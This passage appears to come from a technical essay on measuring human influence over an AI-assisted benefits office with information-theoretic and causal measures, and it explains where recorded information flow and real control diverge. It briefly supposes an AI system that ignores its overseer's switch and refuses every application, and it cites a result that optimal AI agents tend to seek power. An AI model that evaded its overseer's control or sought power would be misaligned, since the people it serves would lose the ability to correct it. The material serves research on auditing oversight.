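3. Once the inputs so far and the earlier outputs are known, the message does not help predict the next output, because it reaches the channel only through the inputs. It can therefore drop out of each term.
4. What remains is I(A₁…Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁) at each step, and the sum of these terms is the directed information.

No code can convey more bits than the maximum directed information from a channel's inputs to its outputs, taken over all rules for choosing each input from the earlier inputs and outputs. For broad classes of channels, suitable codes can get as close to this maximum as desired if the channel is used for long enough, so the maximum per step is the capacity with feedback.

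Feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, because no term in the directed information sum can exceed the capacity without feedback. If the service errs at random one day in ten, independently of the past, the official's capacity is 0.53 bits a day whether or not she sees yesterday's decision. Feedback can raise capacity when the channel has a changing internal state that past outputs partly reveal.

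Tsur and colleagues describe an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that finds the maximum directed information for channels with few inputs and outputs. It updates the input rule for the last step first and works backward, because the best early choice depends on what the sender will do later. Each round gives upper and lower bounds on the maximum, and the algorithm stops when they are nearly equal.

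### Closed-loop empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Philippe Capdepuy with extending empowerment in 2011 to agents that respond to what they see, by replacing mutual information with directed information. If the world starts in state x₀, closed-loop empowerment over n steps is

max Σ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Xₜ | x₀, X₁…Xₜ₋₁),

where the maximum is over all rules for choosing each action from the actions and states so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed sequence is one of the permitted rules. It is also at most n times log₂ of the number of actions.

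Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, showed how to calculate directed information recursively. The information from now until the horizon equals the information gained at the next step plus the expected information from the state that follows, just as reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. They minimise the information flowing from the world to the agent to find how little the agent must process to do a given task well. When there is no given task, they maximise the information flowing from the agent to the world, so that the agent is ready for any target. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) is about the maximum information flowing from an agent's observations to its actions, which researchers call the agent's plasticity. For a person who works with an AI system, this is the direction in which the system could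 shape the person's behaviour.

The closed-loop score can exceed the open-loop score even when seeing results doesn't help the agent, because the closed-loop formula counts the whole route and the usual open-loop formula counts only the final state. In the room of three by three cells, nothing is random, so the agent learns nothing by observing the results of its moves. From the centre, it can reach nine cells in two steps, which gives an open-loop score of 3.17 bits. It can take 21 distinguishable routes, which gives a closed-loop score of 4.39 bits.

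Feedback matters when chance intervenes and the agent can correct for it. Suppose a robot crosses a bridge to a square with eight distinguishable places. At the first step, wind pushes it to the left or right edge with equal probability. At the second, it must move away from that edge or it falls off for good. At the third, it can go to any of the eight places. A robot with a fixed script falls half the time whatever the script, so its empowerment over the final state is half of 3 bits, or 1.5 bits. A robot that sees which edge it is on can reach any of the eight places or choose to fall. These nine possible results give it an empowerment of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Even if the analyst counts the whole route for both robots, the scripted one has only 2.5 bits.

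Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, studied a larger version in a simulated grid. A three-step bridge between cells of deadly water joined a narrow corridor to an open area, and at each step the agent moved at random with some probability. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge, so an agent that moved towards higher empowerment would have stayed on the near side. Empowerment calculated with feedback rose steadily across the bridge. The two scores were equal without noise, and the gap widened as noise increased.

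Their measure, process empowerment, is the largest mutual information between the final state and all the earlier states and actions. Unlike the maximum directed information from actions to states, it also includes the influence of chance events on the final state. Suppose the service ignores the switch, tosses a coin on the first day and repeats the result on the second. Process empowerment over the two days is 1 bit because the first outcome predicts the second, whereas the maximum directed information from the official's settings is 0. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes such noise and describe a variant that leaves it out, but they use the first version because an extension of Blahut–Arimoto can compute it. Some of the gap in the bridge experiment may therefore come from noise rather than better control.

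### Estimating directed information from data

The probabilities in the examples so far are known, but an auditor has to estimate them from a record of limited length. Most methods assume that the relation between the two series stays the same throughout, and this assumption fails if the office replaces its software halfway through the year. Estimation is much harder for whole institutions, which have far more variables and fewer comparable periods than the switch.

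The simplest method counts how often each combination of history and outcome occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. It tends to overestimate the information, because even if the settings have no influence, some will happen to precede approvals more often than refusals, and the formula counts these coincidences as information. The error grows with the history length, because the same number of days is spread over many more combinations.

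Tsur and colleagues give a large-sample formula for the spread of these false readings. For a two-way switch and a two-way outcome over 365 days, it implies that estimates for an office with no influence would average about 0.01 bits a day if the analyst uses today's setting and one day of history. The average rises to 0.06 bits with two days of history and 0.24 with three. The last figure is higher than the true value of 0.19 bits for an official when the service departs from her switch at random one day in four. The formula also provides a significance test. With one day of history, chance alone produces estimates below about 0.025 bits a day 95 per cent of the time.

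With context-tree weighting, the analyst chooses only a maximum history length. The method builds a tree of recent histories and averages the predictions from short and long ones, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far. Two binary series have 4^n possible joint histories of length n, which is about a thousand at five steps and a million at ten. Some directed information estimators that use this method subtract one entropy estimate from another, so they can return a negative number. Others average quantities that are never negative, so random errors can only raise the estimate when the true value is 0.

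Counting continuous measurements, such as waiting times, requires sorting them into bins. Nearest-neighbour estimators instead measure how closely the recorded histories cluster. Tsur and colleagues recommend them for data with few dimensions, because the search for neighbours works poorly beyond about ten. Using five past values from each of two series, plus the next outcome, gives eleven dimensions.

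Neural estimators can handle larger and more varied data. The one that Tsur and colleagues describe in most detail trains two networks to distinguish the real next outcome from a random one. The first network uses the past of both series, the second uses only past outcomes, and the estimate is the difference between their scores. If the first network learns poorly, the estimate tends to be too low. If the second learns poorly, the estimate tends to be too high, because it counts information already in past outcomes as coming from the settings. The estimate approaches the true value as the record grows, but its accuracy is not guaranteed for a record of a given length. Researchers have since built a similar estimator of transfer entropy on transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

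Estimates improve slowly as the record gets longer. Tsur and colleagues report a proof that the error of a general-purpose estimator cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the record's length, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

Analysts commonly check an estimate by shuffling the settings, leaving the outcomes in place and rerunning the same estimator, usually hundreds of times. Any information it finds in the shuffled records is due to chance, so the real estimate should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. Subtracting the shuffled average also removes much of the upward bias. If the settings follow a pattern, such as more refusals on Mondays, shuffling single days destroys it and can make the range of chance results too narrow. Shuffling whole weeks, or shifting the entire record by some weeks, preserves most of the pattern.

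Shuffling also removes the official's response to earlier outcomes, so an analyst who relies on this check can miss an error in the history length. When she copied yesterday's outcome and the service repeated its own decisions from two days earlier, an estimate using one day of history gave a false 0.53 bits. With a year of data, shuffled versions of that record would give estimates close to 0, so the false result would look highly significant. The analyst would find the error only by adding a second day of past outcomes.

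## Where recorded information flow and causal control come apart

More data can reduce estimation errors, but even the exact directed information can differ from an official's influence over outcomes. Five versions of the switch show how large the difference can be. In each version, the setting comes before the outcome and the days are independent of one another, so each day adds H(O) − H(O|S) to the directed information. The table compares this amount with the official's one-day empowerment, which is the capacity of the switch when somebody sets it from outside. In the last two versions, the outcome is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, so it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

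| Version | How the outcome comes about | Directed information in the record (bits a day) | Capacity under intervention (bits a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | The service obeys the switch; the official tosses a coin for each setting | 1 − 0 = 1 | Two settings, two outcomes: log₂ 2 = 1 |
| Idle switch | The service obeys the switch; she always sets 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| Shared news | The service ignores the switch; both follow the same news, which is good on half the days | 1 − 0 = 1 | Either setting gives even odds: 1 − 1 = 0 |
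| Regulator | Disturbance XOR switch; the disturbance is a fair coin, and she always cancels it | The outcome is always 0: 0 − 0 = 0 | Disturbance seen: log₂ 2 = 1. Unseen: 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Secret key | Switch XOR a random key that the AI system holds; she tosses a coin for each setting | 1 − 1 = 0 | Without the key: 1 − 1 = 0. With it: log₂ 2 = 1 |

When a coin flip decides each setting, the two measures agree because no other factor can have caused both the setting and the outcome. An auditor who knows the settings were chosen this way can treat the log as the result of an experiment.

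Directed information underestimates control in the idle switch example, because the official never uses her power, and overestimates it in the shared news example, as it did with the shared risk score. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on control.

The regulator's office is a simple model of human oversight. Suppose the AI system drafts a decision on each application, half the drafts are wrong, and the switch reverses the draft. The outcome is 1 if the final decision is wrong. If an official recognises every wrong draft and reverses only those, the outcome is always 0, whether or not she reverses the draft. The directed information is therefore 0, even though she could make any final decision right or wrong. If she could not tell which drafts were wrong, reversing one would leave the chance of an error at one half, and her capacity would be 0.

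With the secret key, the official's setting helps determine every outcome, but she cannot choose any of them, just as she could not when the service reversed her switch on unpredictable days. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) compare this arrangement to the one-time pad, a cipher whose coded text gives no information about the message without the key.

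The last two offices follow the same equation and differ only in who knows the other input. If the AI system gave the official each day's key in advance, and she used it to hold the outcome at 0, she would gain complete control while the directed information stayed at 0.

### Common causes and missing variation

Conditioning on the news lowers the directed information in the shared-news office to 0, as conditioning on the risk score did. But the same happens in an office where the service obeys the switch and the official sets it according to the news. Once the onlooker knows the news, the settings add no information about the decisions, although the official determines every one. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, raise this objection to any measure that conditions on a common cause. If one variable copies another, conditioning on the original reduces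 the copy's measured influence to 0.

The two offices leave identical logs of news, settings and outcomes, so any quantity calculated from those logs is the same for both. But the capacity is 0 in one office and 1 in the other. This difference can't be calculated from the logs because they contain no day on which the official went against the news.

If the official goes against the news at random on one day in ten, the offices can be told apart, because the conditioned directed information is 0.47 bits a day where the service obeys her and 0 where it follows the news. An auditor who relies on such days has to assume that her departures have no cause that also affects the service, such as a telephone call to both her and the service's operators.

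Recording everything available does not solve the problem either, because conditioning can create links as well as remove them. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs*, analyze a model of four signals in which two have independent noise. A link between these two appears when the analyst conditions on the present value of another signal whose noise is correlated with both. In the secret-key office, likewise, the key and the official's setting are separate coin tosses, but anyone who knows the outcome can work out one from the other, so conditioning on the outcome creates one bit of dependence between them.

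Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, tested transfer entropy on simulated networks of coupled oscillators whose true connections they knew. In a chain where one oscillator drove a second, which drove a third, transfer entropy from the first to the third was positive, although they had no direct connection. In another network, it was positive from one oscillator to another that it did not influence, even indirectly. The first oscillator had retained a trace of the second's earlier state, which the analysis left out because it used only one step of history. When two coupled oscillators synchronised, transfer entropy was zero in both directions, because each one's past already contained the information in the other's past.

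Sun and Bollt propose correcting the errors in the networks with causation entropy, which conditions on the other relevant series as well as the target's own past. They want to find direct connections, so the two ends of the chain should score zero. Someone assessing human influence may want a nonzero score there, since an official who acts only through a clerk still decides the case. Causation entropy also cannot help with the synchronised pair, because its two records are the same.

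### Influence that belongs to no single source

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue that transfer entropy can overstate the flow of information and understate influence. They define a flow from one process to another as information in the second process's present that is caused solely by the first process's past. They give two small examples in which transfer entropy does not match this definition.

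The example of overstatement can be recast as an office where an official's setting of 1 makes the service reverse yesterday's decision and a setting of 0 makes it repeat that decision. If the settings are random, the transfer entropy from the official to the service is 1 bit a day. But neither the settings nor the past decisions help predict the new decision on their own, so an analyst will credit the whole bit to whichever of the two they consider second. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two together and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to one of them.

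This objection is weaker against a measure of control than against a measure of flow. An official who remembers yesterday's decision can secure whichever decision she wants today, so 1 bit is the right figure for her capacity. But she needs the memory to do this, and the transfer entropy would be the same if she had none.

To show that transfer entropy can understate influence, James and colleagues let two random series determine a third by XOR. As with the official and her supervisor, neither source alone provides any information about the outcome, but each provides 1 bit once the other is known. They say that directed information has the same flaws because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

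They explain both errors with a scheme called partial information decomposition. It divides what two sources tell us about an outcome into four parts: a redundant part R that either source provides, the unique parts U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part Y that only the two together provide. For the first source,

information without conditioning = U₁ + R,

information conditioned on the other source = U₁ + Y.

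Conditioning thus removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. In the secret-key office, the entire bit is synergy between the official's setting and the key. James and colleagues think the unique part might be a suitable measure of flow, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

XOR is an extreme case. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated the transfer entropy for all 16 ways in which two random binary inputs can determine a binary output. It was correct in the six cases where at most one input matters, but missed the whole bit for XOR and its negation. The other eight cases include the office where two officials must both approve an application. Each official's transfer entropy there is 0.31 bits, for a sum of 0.62, while the outcome has 0.81 bits of entropy, so about a quarter of the total (0.19 bits) is missing.

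Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small artificial brains made of such two-input gates to find out how often this matters in practice. The brains learned to detect motion perfectly in 98 of 100 runs and to locate a sound perfectly in 71 of 100. When the researchers applied transfer entropy to recordings of the brains, it failed to detect some real causal links and indicated others that did not exist. The error depended strongly on the task, so the results don't provide a general correction that an auditor could apply to an institution.

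### Prediction and effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, say that much of the dispute comes from using one word for two ideas. Information transfer is how much knowing a source's state helps predict a target's next state. Causal effect is how much changing the source would alter the target. They measure the first with transfer entropy and the second with an interventional information flow that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed in 2008.

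They compared transfer entropy and interventional flow on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, number 54, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. In the background, a cell's last 16 states predict its next state almost perfectly, so transfer entropy from its neighbour is close to zero. The interventional flow is still strong there, because changing the neighbour would change the cell. Transfer entropy is high where a glider passes, but the interventional flow is no greater than in the background.

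Averaged over the whole automaton, transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when Lizier and Prokopenko also conditioned on the right-hand neighbour. The interventional flow was 0.523 bits. A settled routine between officials and an AI system could resemble the automaton's background. If each responds to the other in the same way every week, earlier decisions predict later ones, so the recorded flow falls even though the routine depends on both.

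Janzing and colleagues take an even simpler example, mutual copying, from Ay and Polani. Suppose the service follows yesterday's setting and the official copies yesterday's decision. If neither makes mistakes, the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, because the decision from two days ago already predicts today's.

Janzing and colleagues then add a small error rate to each copy. With random errors on one day in ten, the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits a day, and the mutual information between a setting and the decision it produces is 0.53 bits. With errors on one day in a hundred, the service follows its settings more reliably and the mutual information rises to 0.92 bits, but the transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits a day, when a measure of control should rise.

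The defence of transfer entropy is that it was meant to measure prediction. On this view, its value of nearly zero in the automaton's background is correct, because the neighbour adds almost nothing to what an observer can learn from the cell's past. Lizier and Prokopenko accept both sets of figures and use transfer entropy to study how a system stores and moves information. James and colleagues also accept transfer entropy as a reduction in uncertainty and dispute only its interpretation as a flow. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami blame Shannon's mutual information, which compares two variables at a time, rather than the formula for transfer entropy.

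This defence is sound, but it requires giving up the claim that someone assessing human influence would need. Lizier and Prokopenko offer a partial substitute for cases where nobody can intervene. They shortened the history to one step, the only part of a cell's past that acts on it directly, and conditioned on the other neighbour. Transfer entropy was then 0.521 bits, almost the same as the interventional flow.

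The method requires the analyst to know which variables act on the target and how far back in time, which is often what the analyst is trying to discover. Transfer entropy was also positive for a source two cells away, too far to have any effect in one step. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend establishing the causes first, then measuring transfer only from those.

### Measures built on intervention

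Ay and Polani's measure replaces observed probabilities with the probabilities that follow an intervention. In the simplest case, it is the mutual information between settings and outcomes when somebody sets the switch from outside but uses each setting as often as the official did:

I(S → O) = Σ p(s) p(o | do(s)) log₂ [p(o | do(s)) / p̂(o)],

where p̂(o) is the average of p(o | do(s)) over those settings. Taking the maximum over the frequencies p(s) would turn this quantity into capacity under intervention.

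The measure corrects the error in the shared-news office. Both settings give a one-half probability of approval, so the logarithm and the flow are both zero. An analyst can also intervene to hold other variables fixed, which separates direct influence from influence that passes through those variables.

In return, the analyst has to know the interventional probabilities. One can obtain them by intervening or by knowing the mechanism in detail. Sometimes one can also calculate them from observed data with Pearl's back-door adjustment. If the news N is the only common cause,

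p(o | do(s)) = Σ p(o | s, n) p(n), summed over the values n of the news.

The adjustment takes the outcomes recorded for each setting under each kind of news and averages them, weighted by how often each kind of news occurred. It requires data on every combination of setting and news. In the shared-news office, the official never sets approval on a day of bad news, so the record has no outcomes for that combination. Lizier and Prokopenko had the same problem when they tested for effects from two cells away. The automaton never produced some of the combinations they needed, so they had to use their knowledge of its rule instead.

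Janzing and colleagues approached the problem by listing the properties that a measure of causal strength ought to have. They draw causes as arrows in a diagram and propose five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without them must still be consistent with the observed dependences.
- If one variable is the only cause of another and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow is their mutual information.
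- The strength of an arrow depends only on how its target responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
- The strength is at least as large as the mutual information between cause and effect, given the effect's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. It cuts the arrow from the switch to the outcome and feeds the open end with random settings, drawn as often as the official used them. The strength is the relative entropy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original office and the office after the cut. With Z as the other cause of the outcome, this is

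C = Σ p(s, o, z) log₂ [p(o | s, z) / Σ p(o | s′, z) p(s′)],

where the inner sum is over the settings s′.

They illustrate the cut with a vaccine. An experimenter gives the same number of doses to people at random instead of to those who ask for them, and the measure captures how much this changes the pattern of infections. In the regulator's office, the equivalent is to shuffle the official's reversals among the applications. Unlike in the shuffling test for a recorded estimate, the shuffled instructions go into the service and change what it does. The final decision, which was always right, is now wrong half the time. Given its setting and disturbance, each day that used to occur had a probability of 1 before the cut and has a probability of 0.5 after it, so the strength is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit.

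The next table applies both interventional measures to the five offices. The "other input" is the news, the disturbance or the key.

| Version | Ay and Polani's flow (bits a day) | The same flow with the other input held fixed | Janzing and colleagues' strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 1 | No other input | 1 |
| Idle switch | 0 | No other input | 0 |
| Shared news | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
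| Secret key | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ay and Polani's flow is 0 in the regulator's office even with the disturbance held fixed, because the official then always chooses the same response. Janzing and colleagues point out this defect using the same XOR arrangement. With the disturbance still held fixed, the flow rises to 0.47 bits if the official misjudges one draft in ten and to 1 bit if she ignores the drafts and tosses a coin, so worse oversight is measured as more influence. The strength that Janzing and colleagues define is 1 bit in all three cases.

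Causal strength also corrects the figures for mutual copying. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) applies it to time series and describes it as useful there because a series may be easy to predict from its own past without that past being its cause. The paper also notes that causal strength is an average and does not show how influence differs from one occasion to another.

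None of these interventional measures detects the official's power over the idle switch, because they all depend on how often she actually uses each setting. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information a measure of "factual" influence and capacity a measure of "potential" influence. They chose to measure factual influence because data on rarely used settings are scarce. An overseer rarely uses emergency powers, so this choice suits the study of ordinary influence better than the study of safeguards.

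The joint strength of several arrows can also differ from the sum of their separate strengths. Suppose the official sends each instruction through three clerks and the service follows the majority. Replacing one clerk's message with a random one never changes the decision, so each clerk's arrow has zero strength. Cutting all three arrows removes her influence, so their joint strength is 1 bit, which an auditor who tested one arrow at a time would miss.

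To calculate the strength, an analyst needs the correct causal diagram, with no hidden common causes, and must know how the service would respond to combinations of inputs that never occur. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone cannot reveal these responses, even when the diagram is correct. They tested their estimator only on simulated data from linear models. Some estimates were significantly biased, and the errors were large when there was very little noise.

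### Why good regulation leaves no correlation

The failure in the regulator's office extends to any system that holds something steady. In an analogy credited to the economist Milton Friedman, a house has a good thermostat. The furnace burns more fuel in cold weather, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. An observer who knew nothing about heating would find no correlation between fuel use and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace was useless and that cold weather had no effect indoors.

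*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives a mathematical version. A simulated controller adds its output to an outside disturbance, and the sum is the quantity it controls. It keeps adjusting its output until the sum equals a target. The table shows the correlations between these quantities over a 1,000-second run.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal connection | Correlation |
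|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these runs, so the two direct connections were undetectable. The strongest correlation was between two variables that affect each other only through a third, and neither had a detectable correlation with that third variable.

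Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a causal connection will normally leave some correlation. The usual argument is that two effects would cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. Kennaway replies that a control system works by cancelling effects. The correlations stay near zero even when the controller's settings change or the observer collects more data, whereas a larger sample would reveal a weak effect.

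In another run, Kennaway let the observer record 90 per cent of the variation in the disturbance, which helped little. The output plus the whole disturbance equals the controlled quantity exactly, but the output plus the recorded part had a correlation of only 0.132 with that quantity. A good controller keeps the controlled quantity so steady that even a small unrecorded part of the disturbance varies more than it does.

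Kennaway mostly studied correlations. Information measures can detect relationships that correlation misses, but not in the regulator's office, where the outcome is constant and so has no entropy. The directed information would still be 0 if the official misjudged one draft in ten at random. Some final decisions would then be wrong, but errors would be equally common whether or not she reversed the draft. An auditor who also knew which drafts were wrong would find 0.47 bits, but would find 0 if the official made no mistakes.

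Kennaway's controller is linear, and its output acts on the controlled quantity without a detectable correlation between the two. Liang (2015) appears to contradict this result in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, where he concludes that causation implies correlation in linear systems. But he defines causation as a nonzero value of his own measure of information flow, which he derives from a system's equations. Given Kennaway's example, Liang's conclusion cannot cover every physical influence in a linear system with feedback.

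Intervention also needs care when a regulator is present. An experimenter who tries to set the regulated quantity must either overpower the regulator, which shows little about its normal operation, or accept that the regulator will cancel the change. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed beside a thermostat makes the heating turn down, and the rest of the room gets colder. An experimenter who did not know about the thermostat might try to find out how the furnace senses candles.

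He recommends the Test for the Controlled Variable, which the psychologist William Powers developed. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change a variable and checks whether the variable stays nearly constant. If it does, the experimenter looks for whatever opposed the disturbance. In the benefits office, an auditor could slip known errors into the drafts. If the final decisions stay correct and the official's reversals match the planted errors, she is probably the regulator. But the service might be correcting the errors itself, so to make sure, the auditor would have to disconnect the official's switch for some test cases.

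### How much regulation is possible

A regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. In terms of entropy, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and O for the outcome,

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The law applies only when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any fixed response. Suppose each draft has one of eight equally likely kinds of fault (3 bits of disturbance), and the official has a switch with two positions (1 bit of response). With the switch in either position, no two faults give the same result. Any result can therefore come from at most two faults, one for each position. Eight faults must then produce at least four different results, so at least 2 bits of variation remain however she sets the switch.

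If the condition does not hold, she may do better. A switch that suspends all payments gives the same result for every fault, so a single response removes all the variation. This can be useful in an emergency, but it also stops the office from doing its work.

The proof shows that knowledge matters as well as the number of responses. For a fixed response, the outcome identifies the disturbance, so H(O|R) = H(D|R). The outcome's total entropy is at least as large, which gives

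H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The mutual information I(D;R) measures how closely the responses follow the disturbances, and it cannot exceed H(R). As long as the condition holds, an official who has a thousand possible responses but cannot tell one fault from another does no better against the faults than an official with a single response.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a related limit on what sensing can add. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts and C the controller's state after it has measured X. The control achieved is the reduction in the system's entropy, ΔH. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that

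ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(closed) is the reduction with the measurement and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without it. Each bit that the controller senses is therefore worth at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

In the regulator's office, half the drafts are wrong, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. The official cannot reduce it without checking the drafts, because reversing all or none of them leaves half the decisions wrong. If she recognises wrong drafts perfectly, she senses 1 bit and removes 1 bit. If she misjudges one draft in ten, she senses 0.53 bits. Following her judgement then leaves one decision in ten wrong, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so she has removed 0.53 bits, which is the maximum. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines a controller as optimal, in terms of information, when its gain from sensing equals the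 information it sensed.

The inequality gives only an upper limit. An official who sees every error but has a disconnected switch senses 1 bit and removes no entropy. The inequality also applies only to a single measurement followed by a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the entropy of physical systems under repeated feedback. Finally, entropy reduction measures how steady the outcome is, not whether it is good. An official who misread the switch and reversed the correct drafts instead of the wrong ones would get a perfect score for entropy reduction even though every final decision was wrong.

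### Steering and regulating

The official with random settings steers, because her choices make the outcomes differ. The official who corrects drafts regulates, because she keeps the outcomes the same when conditions change. If somebody fixed the switch in one position, the steering official's outcomes would lose their 1 bit of entropy, and the regulating official's would gain 1 bit. A measure that increases with variation in outcomes therefore misses regulation, and one that increases with steadiness counts steering as a loss of control.

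A formula combining the two would not help if it used only recorded data. Suppose another office has an AI system that corrects all its own drafts, and the official's switch is disconnected. She does not know this and still sets the switch to 1 whenever a draft is wrong. The log of wrong drafts, settings and final decisions is the same as in the regulator's office, although she contributes nothing. Any measure computed from the log would therefore give the two officials the same score. Likewise, the steering official's log of settings and outcomes is indistinguishable from the log in the shared-news office.

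Most officials do some of both, since they choose a policy and then deal with whatever threatens it. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the controller's target also changed over time. The controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.031 with the disturbance, while the output's correlation with each was about 0.72 in magnitude. Anyone who compared the target with the controlled quantity would have seen at once that the controller was succeeding. But an observer often has to infer the target, because it lies inside the organism or person doing the controlling, and if it stays constant throughout the record, it has no correlation with anything.

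## Influence over things nobody wants: bringing goals into the measure

Suppose the AI system in the benefits office stops following the official's switch and refuses every application, but lets her choose among 16 typefaces for the refusal letter. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 4, because she can now produce 16 distinguishable letters instead of two decisions. Yet she can no longer decide whether an application is approved, which was the only choice that mattered to the applicants.

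All the measures so far count a bit the same whether it decides if a country goes to war or which side of a table a dust particle lies on. Shannon could ignore what messages mean because a telephone line has to carry them all, but someone assessing human influence can't ignore meaning. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the possible states of the world. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each dust particle is. The more finely an analyst describes the world, the larger the share of an agent's bits that may concern things nobody wants.

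### Counting only useful bits

Early attempts to separate useful bits from the rest focused on what an agent knows. Daniel Polani and colleagues defined relevant information as the least information about the world that an agent's actions must reflect for the agent to reach a given level of success. Suppose an official must decide on an application file with 20 independent yes-or-no entries, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the correct decision depends on one of them. The file contains 20 bits, but the relevant information is 1 bit. If the official may get one case in ten wrong, 0.53 bits is enough.

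In 2011, Sander van Dijk and Polani applied the idea to the agent's own goal. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, van Dijk and Polani's "relevant goal information" is the minimum information about the goal that a policy must use, and sudden rises in it mark natural subgoals. Suppose several rooms lie behind the same door. A person heading to any of them can take the same path until she is through the door. She then needs to know which room she is going to, so the doorway is a subgoal.

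Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to approaches in which an outsider assigns the goal, because information then has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal but not necessarily for the system. They start instead from a goal they consider intrinsic, the system's continued existence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to go on existing.

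To find semantic information, researchers scramble some of the correlations between a system and its environment and compare how well the system survives with and without the scrambling. For example, a bird remembers where it has hidden food. If an experimenter moved such birds to random forests, more would starve, so their memories contain semantic information. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't affect whether the rocks survive, so their correlations with the fields contain none. Information can also have negative value, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. The most thorough scrambling that leaves survival unchanged removes the meaningless bits and keeps the meaningful ones.

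This method has two drawbacks for assessing human influence. It measures what a system knows about its surroundings, whereas the official's problem is what she can do to hers. Survival is also too narrow a goal, because scrambling everything she knows about the applications would hardly affect how long she lives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let researchers replace survival with another function, but choosing that function again means assigning a goal from outside.

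### POWER: average success over many reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onward, where each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they write POWER, averages this value over a probability distribution of reward functions:

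POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor in front keeps the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1). Going from 8 states to 16 adds a full bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.89 to 0.94, because the best of 16 options is usually only slightly better than the best of 8.

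The average also reflects stakes. Being able to choose between two outcomes adds 1/6 to the score if their rewards range from 0 to 1, and 167 if they range from 0 to 1,000. POWER can therefore rank a choice about war above a choice about dust, but only if someone has built those stakes into the reward distribution. The score depends heavily on that distribution. If it rewards only approvals, a service that approves every application gets the maximum score even though the official's switch does nothing.

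Turner and colleagues prove a result that does not depend on one particular distribution over reward functions. They start with any such distribution and rearrange which states get which rewards, in every possible way. If the options at one state include a copy of those at another, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many rearrangements as it has less. This supports the intuition that more options mean more power, but the result counts every rearrangement equally, and real people's goals are not spread evenly over them. Turner and colleagues were mainly interested in AI agents, and they prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for such agents under most reward functions.

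Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because of how empowerment treats the steps before the horizon. Suppose an official chooses between two options on Monday. In one office she must repeat that choice on Tuesday, and in another she can choose again. If empowerment counts only the state at the horizon, it is 1 bit in both offices, whether the horizon is Monday or Tuesday. POWER is higher in the second office when rewards are independent, because she can get the better result on both days. They acknowledge that measuring the capacity from actions to whole routes could fix this. Closed-loop empowerment measures that capacity, and gives 1 bit for the first office and 2 for the second.

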